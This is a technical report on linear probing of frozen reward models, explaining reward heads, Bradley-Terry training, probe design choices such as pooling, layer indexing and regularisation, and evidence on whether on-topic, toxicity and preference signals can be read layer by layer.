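# Linear probing of Transformer layers for on-topic, toxicity and preference signals in frozen reward models

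## What are a reward encoder, a frozen layer and a linear probe?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, which is higher for replies it rates as better. Developers train it on pairs of replies that people have compared, then use its scores to steer the training of chatbots. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In linear probing, a researcher records the numbers that the network computes at an intermediate layer and, without changing the network, fits a very simple classifier to test whether those numbers are enough to predict a label. Repeating this at every layer shows how prediction improves or worsens with depth.

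The three labels of interest are whether a reply fits its prompt, whether it is toxic, and whether people preferred it to another reply. No published study appears to have probed for all three in one frozen reward model, so the evidence has to come from experiments on different models and datasets. Some of these experiments used reward models, and many used the language models that developers turn into reward models.

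### Hidden states and layers

A Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention adds to a token's vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. A small feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, so the result is a running sum. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, the description of a software library for interpreting reward models, writes the state after the last layer as

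h_final = h_embed + Σ (attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ),

where h_embed is the starting vector and the sum runs over all layers ℓ. The vector that a Transformer holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state at that layer. Because layers add to the sum, something that an early layer contributes can stay in place until a later layer cancels it.

One of the models that Nadaf studies has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a prompt and reply totaling 300 tokens produce about 39 million numbers, none of which are labeled.

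### From language model to reward model

An ordinary language model ends in an "unembedding" layer, which converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI's researchers removed that layer from a fine-tuned GPT-3 and trained the rest to output one number instead, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). What takes the place of the missing layer is the reward head, a linear map from a hidden state h to a score:

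r(x, y) = w·h + b,

with x the prompt, y the reply, w a learned vector of weights and b a constant.

Nobody supplies the correct score for a reply, only the information that one reply beat another. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, bridges the gap. It sets the probability that the chosen reply wins at exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)), which simplifies to σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

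loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried seven alternatives to this loss on a 27-billion-parameter model, and none had a better average on their test.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to both does not change it, and because the two replies share a prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 3 on another. The loss acts directly only on the state from which the head computes its score. Training also adjusts the earlier layers, but only insofar as this improves the final ranking. The loss does not require topic or toxicity to be easy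 to read anywhere in the network. If they are, either this resulted from pretraining or they were useful for ranking.

The model's design determines which token's state goes to the head. In a bidirectional encoder, each token can attend to the tokens before and after it, so every token's state can draw on the whole text. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), built on Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3 encoder, is one example. In a decoder, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so only the last token's state can draw on the whole text. The default design in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore applies a linear head to the final layer's state at the last real token. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), developers following the standard recipe discard the outputs at all other tokens in both training and use.

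The most important open decoder models in this report are Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. For Skywork-Reward, Liu and colleagues took two finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, replaced the final layer with a randomly initialised reward head, and trained for two passes over about 80,000 pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a newer series, but Nadaf's 2026 experiments use the older 8B model. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM. Its head predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small additional network, the gate, weights each rating according to the prompt.

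In a decoder, the states of the prompt's tokens cannot contain information about the reply, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. A probe trained on the average of all token states therefore mixes in many vectors that contain nothing about the reply. In an encoder, prompt tokens can attend to the reply, so their states can contain information about it. Wang and colleagues use a decoder, and their gate takes the state at the last token of the prompt, which the model already computes when it processes the prompt and reply together.

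In this report, "reward encoder" means a reward model without its reward head, used to turn text into hidden-state vectors. "Encoder" describes this use, so a model with a decoder architecture can be a reward encoder too.

### Linear probes and why the model stays frozen

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the layer-by-layer method. For each layer k of an image classifier, they fitted a separate linear classifier, softmax(W h_k + b), to predict the image's class from that layer's features h_k. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities.) With only two classes, such as toxic and not toxic, the probe reduces to σ(w·h + b), which has one weight per number in the hidden state, plus a constant. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Fitting a probe is a convex problem,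 so there are no false minima to get stuck in, and a poor score does not come from an unlucky start.

A linear probe can pick out a label only if the two classes already lie roughly on opposite sides of a flat boundary in the space of hidden states. A frozen layer's weights do not change while the probe trains. If they did, the network could learn the label from the probe's training data, and the probe's success would not show what the hidden states contained beforehand.

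*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an idea of what freezing leaves out. They used a chat model, not a reward model, to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. Their better linear probes performed between two separately trained classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. Retraining only the main model's final layer brought performance close to that of a classifier using 25%. This gap shows how much a modest amount of training can add to frozen states, though it doesn't measure the effect of unfreezing alone, because a whole layer is a far more powerful classifier than a linear probe.

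ArmoRM uses the same technique in a working product. Wang and colleagues froze an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, saved its final-layer states to disk and fitted the 19 ratings by ordinary linear regression on a CPU. They call this step linear probing. The finished system scored 89.0 on the RewardBench test, against 83.6 for the original reward model, but part of that gain comes from the gate, which they trained on preference pairs.

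A linear probe tests whether a layer holds information in a form that a linear classifier can use, as Alain and Bengio explain. By the data processing inequality, a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Yet their probes improved with depth. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, because later layers had put the information into a form that was easier to use. In a Transformer, the theorem applies to the states of all tokens taken together, so a single token's state can gain information with depth as attention brings it in from other tokens. If probe accuracy at the last token rises with depth, information may have arrived there, layers may have rearranged it, or both.

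Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Some of what a probe finds may therefore not come from the network's training, so a score means little without a baseline. Below, "linearly decodable" means that a linear probe predicts the label on unseen examples better than suitable baselines do. A label can be linearly decodable even if the model doesn't use that information.

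### Three signals of different form

Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the label their networks had been trained to predict, but they point out that probes can be trained on any other label. The three labels here differ in how much text is needed to define them. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), which adds hand-built features to encoder reward models, the toxicity score t(y) depends only on the reply, while the similarity score s(x, y) also depends on the prompt. Each preference example consists of a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected one.

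- The **toxicity signal** is information on whether a text is insulting, threatening, hateful or otherwise abusive, as a dataset's labels define it. It can be a property of one text, with no prompt in sight.
- The **on-topic signal** is information on whether a reply fits its prompt. No reply is off topic by itself.
- The **preference signal** is information on which of two replies to the same prompt a person chose. A reply that wins one comparison may lose the next.

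An example from OpenAssistant's model card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, shows the difference between the on-topic, toxicity and preference signals. Someone just out of jail asks for suggestions about the future, and one reply is "Go back to jail you scum". That reply is on topic, toxic and, according to the card, ranked below a kind one. A lasagne recipe would be off topic and harmless, and would presumably also rank below the kind reply.

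The natural probe for preference takes as input the chosen reply's state minus the rejected reply's state. The reward head already does this at the last layer, since r_chosen − r_rejected equals w·(h_chosen − h_rejected) after the constant b cancels. The reward model therefore has a built-in preference probe, but only at that layer, and it has no built-in probe for topic or toxicity.

### Datasets and scores

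Six datasets recur in the experiments.

- **HH-RLHF**, from Anthropic, contains conversations with two alternative final replies, one of which a crowdworker chose as more helpful or less harmful.
- **UltraFeedback** has GPT-4's ratings of replies from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, plus an overall score; researchers usually convert these into pairs.
- **Nectar** has GPT-4's rankings of seven replies to each prompt.
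- **Civil Comments** consists of readers' comments from news sites, each with the share of human raters who found it toxic. It has no prompts and replies.
- **RewardBench** tests reward models on trios of prompt, chosen reply and rejected reply, covering chat, safety and reasoning.
- **LLMBar** pairs a reply that follows an instruction with one that departs from it, sometimes more attractively written; RewardBench borrows from it.

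In UltraFeedback and Nectar, "preferred" means preferred by a language model, which fits the definition above only loosely. The datasets are also not fully separate. Liu and colleagues learned that about 5,400 prompts in their first training set overlapped with RewardBench, and they reduced the overlap to 445 prompts in a second version. A reward model can therefore have been trained on examples that were held out from the probe's training data.

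Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly or, for pairs, the share in which the chosen reply gets the higher score. Chance accuracy is 50% for pairs, but for single texts it depends on the mix of classes. If one comment in ten is toxic, a classifier that always answers "not toxic" reaches 90%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on this mix. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Chance accuracy is 25% on most parts of RewardBench 2, a later test with four replies per prompt. An independent developer's card, *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, reports that the OpenAssistant encoder averages 32.0 on that test.

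The highest accuracy a probe can be expected to reach also differs between signals. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models trained on their choices predicted them with 72.4% accuracy, or 69.6% for labelers whose choices were not in the training data. OpenAssistant reports 69.25% accuracy for its encoder on HH-RLHF. A preference probe with 70% accuracy may therefore be close to the best the labels allow, but the same accuracy would be poor for detecting blatant insults. Very high scores are also suspect. The same encoder reaches 99.88% on a set of synthetic pairs, and OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern in the text reveals the answer.

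## How is a layer-by-layer probing experiment carried out?

To find the depth at which a label can be read from a reward model's intermediate states, a researcher needs labeled texts, access to those states and a logistic regression routine. The usual procedure has eight steps.

1. Choose labeled texts and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Keep both replies to a prompt in the same set.
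2. Run each text through the frozen model. For preference pairs, run the prompt with the chosen reply and the prompt with the rejected reply separately.
3. Record the hidden states at every layer.
4. Pool each text's token states into one vector per layer.
5. Standardise the vectors: subtract each number's average over the training set, and divide by its standard deviation there.
6. For each layer, fit a logistic regression to the training vectors, with a penalty on large weights.
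7. Choose the strength of the penalty, and any other open setting, by performance on the validation set.
8. Score each layer's probe on the untouched test set and plot the results against depth.

Researchers often pool the token states into one vector per layer for each text before saving anything. For 40,000 preference pairs and a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, the pooled vectors take about 21 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Saving the states of every token would take more than six terabytes if each text had 300 tokens.

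In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, for example, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) probed three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after further training on preferences. At each layer, they subtracted the last token's state in the rejected reply from that in the chosen reply to get Δ, and fitted a logistic regression to these differences. If every row were chosen minus rejected, every label would be 1, and a classifier with an intercept (the constant b) could score perfectly without using the states. To prevent this, they entered each difference twice, as +Δ with label 1 and as −Δ with label 0. Leaving out the intercept also works. Mirrored rows have to stay on the same side of the train-test split, or the test set will contain sign-flipped copies of the training data.

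### Which tokens to read

In a decoder, the last token is the natural place to probe because only its state draws on the whole text, and a reward model passes that state to its head. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, compared the last token with the mean of all tokens at every layer of two large decoders, using probes that separate rhetorical questions from sincere ones. A simple probe built from the difference between the two class averages reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers with either method. In deeper layers it reached about 0.8 with the last token and generally less with the mean. Trained classifiers also did no better with the mean, and on the smaller of the two datasets their results with it were unstable from layer to layer. The choice between the last token and the mean can therefore affect how a probe's performance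 changes across layers as well as how high it is.

For preference, though, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* that the last token, the mean and the maximum performed similarly. Their mean covered only the reply's tokens, while Yao and colleagues also averaged over the context, which may explain the disagreement. When Galatolo and Beloucif included the prompt in the average, the chosen and rejected replies no longer formed distinguishable clusters.

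The reason is easy to see in a decoder. Let P be the sum of the prompt's token states and R the sum of the reply's, with p and n tokens respectively. The mean over the whole input is

(P + R) / (p + n).

P is the same for both replies because prompt tokens cannot attend to later tokens. Subtracting one mean from the other cancels P only if the replies are equally long. With a 300-token prompt, the prompt makes up 75% of the average for a 100-token reply and 60% for a 200-token reply, so the difference between the two means also carries information about reply length.

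A trained probe can still work when the average includes the prompt. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, averaged over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, prompt included, and a difference probe picked the preferred HH-RLHF reply in 61.5% of pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif report 57–62% on the same dataset with different models. Methods without trained weights cannot learn to discount the prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, measures how similar chosen and rejected replies are at five layers of a Llama 3 model. It averages over all tokens of the prompt and reply, so part of any similarity it finds may come from the prompts.

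A single insult can make a long reply toxic, but averaging over all the tokens can hide it. A linear probe gives the same result whether the token states are averaged before scoring or each token is scored and the scores are averaged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled probe the second way. Suppose 5 tokens of a 200-token reply score +4 and the other 195 score −1. The mean is −0.88, so the probe classifies the reply as harmless. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, includes a rule that suits such cases, which averages the scores within a sliding window of 16 tokens and keeps the highest average. If the five tokens are adjacent, the highest average is (5 × 4 − 11) / 16 = +0.56, so the probe classifies the reply as toxic.

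The experimenter must also choose which end of a long text to cut. The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, so cutting the end can make the two inputs identical. Kirin therefore keeps the end. But keeping only the end is risky for an on-topic probe, because the cut may remove the prompt that the reply is supposed to fit.

In a bidirectional encoder every token can draw on the whole text, so the last token has no particular advantage as a place to probe. Such models usually have a summary token at the start, which often feeds the classification head. Probe accuracy at this token depends on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes probes in a vision Transformer, a bidirectional encoder for images, that counts objects. In the early layers the probes did poorly at all positions. In the middle layers accuracy rose sharply to above 90%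 at the summary token and climbed steadily at the image patches containing objects. An encoder reward model may behave differently, but this result is a good reason to plot accuracy by layer for both the token that feeds the head and the mean over the reply's tokens. If only the curve for the head's token rises late, the information was probably present earlier at other positions.

### Which layer is layer 14?

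Papers number layers differently. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) uses 0 for the vectors that enter the first layer, so a model with 28 layers has 29 states per token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) also counts from 0, but its layer 0 is the first layer's output, so its layer 14 would be layer 15 in the other scheme. An error of one layer hardly matters when a probe scores about equally well across many layers, but it does matter when a paper claims that a signal appears at a particular layer.

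The starting vectors are a useful baseline, but what this baseline measures depends on pooling. Their mean is close to a list of the words in the text, so a probe on it shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the label. The starting vector at the last token contains no information about the rest of the text. If every text ends with the same marker, this vector is the same for all of them and the probe can only guess. The last-token curve then starts at chance, even if the words in the text would have predicted the label.

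Layer numbers also aren't directly comparable across models of different depth. Sadeghi and Becker use layer 14 in two 32-layer models and layer 21 in a 48-layer model, each about 44% of the way through. In Kirin's model, a layer number alone doesn't identify one point in the computation, because the model applies the same 48 layers four times to each token. He reads the state only after each complete pass, once a normalisation step has rescaled it. This gives four readings across 192 layer applications, which is too few to show where within a pass the signal appears.

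### Penalties, scales and held-out data

For labels y of +1 or −1, the probe at each layer minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where n is the number of training examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because hidden states are long. A probe with 4,096 weights and 1,000 training examples can nearly always separate the two classes perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. As λ approaches zero, a probe on separable data turns toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes' nearest examples. With equal numbers in each class, a very large λ turns it toward the plain difference between the class averages.

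The directions given by trained probes and by the difference of averages can be quite different. On their larger dataset, Yao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two was mostly below 0.7 (1 would mean the same direction). Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which uses another loss, found almost the same direction, so the choice between these two losses seems to matter little. Yao and colleagues also limited the number of weights by compressing each state to its 64 main directions of variation before fitting.

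The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average within-class variance of a number in the hidden state at about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. If the variance is 500,000 times larger, weights about 700 times smaller produce the same spread of scores, and the penalty on them is 500,000 times smaller. The same λ could therefore restrict the Llama probe severely and the Gemma probe hardly at all. Scales can also differ between the layers of one model, since each layer adds to a running sum, so a rise in accuracy from one layer to another might partly reflect a weaker effective penalty. Standardising each layer separately removes most of this problem, and choosing λ separately for each layer removes much of the rest.

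For a difference probe, it is safer to standardise the individual replies' states before taking differences, because their common average then cancels in the subtraction. Standardising unmirrored differences directly would remove the average of chosen minus rejected, which is part of the signal. The averages and standard deviations should come from the training set alone.

The probe fits also have to converge. An outside reviewer of Kirin's draft found that three of his four fits had stopped at the iteration limit, so the results depended on the number of processor threads. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, and after Kirin ran the fits to convergence, the results were identical with one thread and with eight.

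Researchers use validation data to make decisions and test data to compute the final score. Yao and colleagues split their larger dataset into 3,200 training, 797 validation and 1,000 test examples. *When Do Model Internals Help?* uses up to 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 5,000 test examples. It trains some of its probes for 200 passes over the training data and keeps the version of each that does best on the validation data.

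If a study reports only one layer, the layer is also a setting to choose, and picking the one with the best test score would bias that score upward. Galatolo and Beloucif choose the layer on a validation set or use one between the middle of the model and two thirds of the way up. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) choose it by cross-validation within the training data, fitting on some parts, scoring on the part left out, and rotating. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance, and a later sweep over ten depths found that in every model it was within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer on average.

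### Difference probes and single-reply probes

Researchers can probe for preference in two ways. A difference probe is trained on the chosen reply's hidden state minus the rejected reply's. A single-reply probe is trained to classify one reply at a time as "chosen" or "rejected"; to rank a pair, the researcher compares the two replies' scores. Galatolo and Beloucif use single-reply probes to label new pairs.

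The two sound as if they test different ideas about preference, one relative and the other absolute. For linear probes they don't, because

w·(h₁ − h₂) = w·h₁ − w·h₂.

A difference probe scores a pair of replies as w·(h₁ − h₂). A single-reply probe scores each reply separately and ranks the pair by (w·h₁ + b) − (w·h₂ + b), which equals the same expression because b cancels. The two kinds of probe can therefore produce the same rankings.

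In a two-dimensional example, the chosen reply has state (1.0, 0.4), the rejected reply has state (0.6, 0.9), and the probe has weights w = (2, −1). The chosen reply scores 2 × 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the rejected one scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, a margin of 1.3. Subtracting the rejected state from the chosen one first gives (0.4, −0.5), which has the same score, 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The logistic function converts this margin into a probability of about 0.79 that the chosen reply is preferred.

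The example also shows why a single-reply probe can look worse than it is. With b = 0, both replies have positive scores, so the probe labels both "chosen" and gets one wrong, even though it ranks the pair correctly. Kirin's single-reply probe labeled only 54.9% of replies correctly but ranked 60.8% of pairs correctly. His difference probe ranked 61.5% of pairs correctly, and the gap of 0.7 points could be chance (95% interval −0.2 to 1.7). Comparing 54.9% with 61.5% would have made preference look far more relative than the evidence supports.

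The two probes are trained differently. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores is logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features, an idea that goes back to 1973. Fitting a difference probe at layer 10 therefore amounts to attaching a new reward head there and training only that head. The single-reply probe instead estimates how likely a reply is to win against rivals in general. Kirin trained his difference probe on 32,000 pairs and his single-reply probe on 64,000 replies, with a penalty twice as strong for the difference probe. Such differences can produce different weight vectors even though both probes can represent the same set of rankings.

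Neither probe can show that a model stores preference as a comparison. Both give every reply a number, so if A beats B and B beats C on the same prompt, A must beat C. They cannot represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, Kirin's example of a preference that exists only in the comparison. The model also reads the two replies in separate runs, so neither state can contain information about the other reply. At most, the states might hold information that is useful only when the two are combined, and detecting it takes a nonlinear classifier with both states as input. Kirin tried this with small neural networks, but the results were inconclusive.

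### Probes that combine tokens and layers

A classifier need not commit to one token or one layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro wanted to detect toxic prompts using states that a chat model computes anyway, and let the probe learn where to look. It works in two stages, first combining the tokens within each layer into a summary vector and then combining the layers' summaries into one vector for a linear classifier. In their "scoring attention" version, each item i (a token in the first stage, a layer in the second) gets a score and a weight:

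s_i = tanh(w·x_i),  α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

and the result is the weighted sum Σ α_i x_i. The simplest version replaces these learned weights with a fixed mean or maximum. The most elaborate uses small self-attention modules. All three leave the chat model frozen.

The table gives Meyoyan and Del Corro's results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labeled for toxicity. F1 combines the share of toxic prompts that a classifier finds with the share of prompts it flags that are toxic. A perfect score is 100. For the last column, they trained the probes on another safety dataset, WildGuardMix.

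| Way of combining tokens and layers | Trained parameters | F1, trained on ToxicChat | F1, trained on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean or maximum | about 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Scoring attention | about 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

Learned mixing clearly beats fixed mixing here, but this doesn't show that it beats the best single layer. The fixed version also blends all the layers, and the ToxicChat comparison includes no probe on one layer of the same model. Meyoyan and Del Corro cite such a single-layer classifier for sentiment. It scored slightly higher than their self-attention probe on two datasets (95.8% against 95.2% on film reviews, 95.9% against 95.4% on short snippets) and much lower on a third that covers several emotions (82.2% against 87.7%). Mixing doesn't always help. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection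 Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), joining the states of three adjacent layers lowered a linear probe's average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956.

The larger difficulty is that a mixed probe no longer shows which layer holds the signal. Meyoyan and Del Corro plot the weights their scoring-attention probe gives to the layers. The weights are spread over layers 17 to 28 for toxic prompts and peak at the last two layers for harmless ones. The two researchers conclude that safety information is distributed across depth, but their probe could not have relied on a single layer even if one had been enough. Its tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no layer can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, and with 29 states none can exceed about 21% of the total. A layer's influence also depends on the size of its states, and a late layer can pass on what an early one added to the running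 sum.

Two compromises still allow each layer to be measured separately. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) fits one strongly penalised linear probe per layer, then a logistic regression on the probes' scores. The regression trains only on scores for examples that the layer probes had not seen, because a probe's scores on its own training data overstate its accuracy. Each layer's accuracy can still be plotted. The attention probe in *ReLope* (2026) learns which tokens to weight but uses only one layer. Fitting one at every layer could detect a signal anywhere in the text and still show which layers carry it. However, each probe would have thousands more parameters to fit, and its combined rule for weighting and scoring tokens would no longer be linear.

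## Can a probe tell whether a reply is on topic?

Whether a reply is on topic depends on its prompt as well as its subject. A lasagne recipe is about cooking whatever the prompt, but it is on topic only if the prompt asked for something like it. There is strong evidence that probes can detect a text's subject, but that doesn't settle whether they can detect if a reply fits its prompt.

### Subject matter in a single text

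In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran abstracts of scientific papers from six fields through 11 decoder models. At every layer, they trained a linear support vector machine on the last token's hidden state for each of the 15 pairs of fields. Accuracy rose toward the final layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers separated all 15 pairs without error at the last layer. For the smallest GPT-2 model, they averaged 96.7% accuracy at the best layer but separated no pair perfectly.

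Saglam and colleagues tested whether a flat boundary could separate the abstracts they had, not whether it could predict the field of new ones, which test accuracy would measure. Each pair of fields had more than 30,000 abstracts. With 4,096 numbers per state, a flat boundary could almost never separate that many texts if they were labelled at random, so Llama's perfect score is not just a product of having many weights. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because larger models have longer states, which make perfect separation easier whatever they contain.

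The result also doesn't depend on a few technical terms. When the researchers masked words, starting with the rarest in general English, computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%, but other pairs of fields remained highly separable up to 50 or 60%.

The experiment shows that a hidden state can contain the subject of a text, which a model presumably needs to judge whether a reply is on topic. But because none of these abstracts came with a prompt, the experiment doesn't show that any layer compares the subject of one text with that of another.

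### Why fit is harder to read

Suppose a model encodes the prompt and the reply in separate runs, and a linear probe receives the two vectors side by side. With p for the prompt's vector and r for the reply's, the probe's score is

s = u·p + v·r + b.

Now take two topics, A and B, with one prompt and one reply on each. Write s(A,B) for the score of prompt A with reply B. Whatever the weights,

s(A,A) + s(B,B) = s(A,B) + s(B,A),

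because both sides contain each prompt once, each reply once and the constant twice. If some threshold t separated matched from mismatched pairs, the left side would be more than 2t and the right side less than 2t, which is impossible.

For example, suppose a prompt about cooking adds 3 to the score and a prompt about tax adds 1, while a reply about cooking adds 2 and a reply about tax adds 0. The matched pairs then score 5 and 1, and both mismatched pairs score 3. A threshold of 4 classifies three of the four pairs correctly, but the AUROC is 0.5, as it is for any other choice of weights. Logistic regression would not find this 75% solution, because matched and mismatched pairs have the same average vector, so the loss is lowest when every weight is zero and each pair gets a probability of 50%. This would happen even if the topic of each text could be read perfectly from the states.

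Comparing two replies to the same prompt doesn't help, because the prompt's contribution cancels:

(u·p + v·r₁ + b) − (u·p + v·r₂ + b) = v·(r₁ − r₂).

If the probe scores a lasagne recipe higher than tax advice when someone asks about dinner, it also scores the recipe higher, by the same margin, when someone asks about tax.

Multiplying the two texts' contributions instead of adding them solves the problem. If topic A has the value +1 and topic B has −1, the product is +1 for matched pairs and −1 for mismatched ones. Cosine similarity multiplies the vectors of two separately encoded texts in this way. Attention does too, which is why it matters that a reward model processes the prompt and the reply together.

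### What joint encoding adds

Each Transformer layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head determines how strongly one token draws on another from a product of their states, xᵀMy, where M is a matrix that the model learned in training. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, studied how this works in cross-encoders, which are bidirectional encoders that take a search query and a document together and return a relevance score. They split a token's state into a part that all query tokens share (or all document tokens) and a part for the token's own content. The attention from a query token to a document token then becomes approximately

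q̄ᵀM d̄ + xᵀM y,

where q̄ and d̄ are the average query and document states, and x and y are now the contents of the two tokens. The first term can direct a query token's attention to the document instead of back to the query. The second can be large when the two contents are similar. Most of the heads that seemed to detect matches had both properties, though some did not.

These heads matched identical tokens in the query and the document in early to middle layers, and different tokens with related meanings in later layers. When a head finds a match, it adds information from the matched token to the running sum, and later layers can convert this information into a form that a linear probe can use. In a decoder, only the reply's tokens can receive this information. In the cross-encoders, information about relevance collected in the query's tokens before it reached the summary token in the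 last few layers. Probing an encoder reward model should therefore also include the mean over the prompt's tokens, since the mean over the reply's tokens might miss part of the signal.

Before the first layer, the sum of all token vectors is the prompt's sum plus the reply's sum. If every prompt and every reply appears equally often in matched and mismatched pairs, logistic regression on this total cannot separate the two classes and starts at chance. Taking the mean divides the total by the number of tokens, which can leave a small clue unless lengths are balanced too. If accuracy then rises above chance at a later layer, the model has combined information from the two texts.

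However, the model may only be matching words. A probe on the starting vectors gives a vocabulary baseline for toxicity but not for fit, because counting the words that two texts share requires comparing them. A few early heads that match identical tokens could therefore produce the whole rise, and the chance-level start would make it look like more than word matching. A vocabulary baseline for fit has to come from measuring word overlap outside the model.

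The two-topic identity also suggests a test of the reward model's own score r:

D = r(A,A) + r(B,B) − r(A,B) − r(B,A).

Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt or only on the reply cancels. D is therefore positive only if matching the reply to the prompt raises the score overall, and differences in zero point between prompts don't affect it. Applying the same formula to the hidden states gives one vector per layer, which is zero wherever the hidden state is just the sum of a prompt term and a reply term.

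### Evidence from relevance models

The experiment closest to probing each layer for whether a reply is on topic is in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, by Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026). They gave six chat models of 4 to 9 billion parameters a search query and a passage, and asked them to judge the passage's relevance. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the state of the last token before the answer to predict relevance labels from human assessors. They kept all passages for the same query in the same data split. Probes did worst in early layers and usually best in middle to late ones.

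The probes' agreement with the assessors was modest. Bernardelle and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On an English web-search collection, with the layer chosen on validation data, kappa was between 0.33 and 0.38 when any degree of relevance counted, and between 0.24 and 0.32 when only passages that answered the query counted. The looser definition is closer to "on topic" because it includes passages that are related to the query without answering it. Kappa also depends on the share of relevant passages, so the lower figures don't prove that it is harder for a probe to detect whether a passage answers the query than whether it is related.

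The models' written judgments were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the probes. Qwen2.5 7B's answers beat its probe under both definitions, with a kappa of 0.38 against 0.35 under the looser one. Llama 3.1 8B's probe did much better than its answers, with a kappa of 0.35 against 0.19. A model can therefore give poor relevance labels even when its hidden states support better ones.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to reward models. The instructions asked the model to judge relevance, and the probe used the model's state just before it answered. A reward model receives no such request. Bernardelle and colleagues also report no word-overlap baseline. They argue against shallow matching because probes trained in one language worked to some extent in others, and because probes worked best in middle to late layers, whereas surface matching should have peaked earlier. Neither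 result rules out word matching. The query and passage were always in the same language, so a signal for "this passage repeats the query's words" could transfer from English to Telugu. That signal could also form early at the passage's tokens and reach the last token only later.

*Probing Ranking LLMs* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan, 2024) gives direct evidence that ranking models contain such a signal. The study covered two *RankLlama* models and two similar rankers. RankLlama is a Llama model fine-tuned for search, and it is built like a decoder reward model but takes a query and a document instead of a prompt and a reply. At each layer, the study fitted penalised linear regressions to predict standard search features from pooled states. The number and the share of query words that occur in the document were both prominent. The probes did not detect BM25, a standard keyword-search score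 that gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. A probe for fit in a model like this could do well on easy examples by using only the share of matching words.

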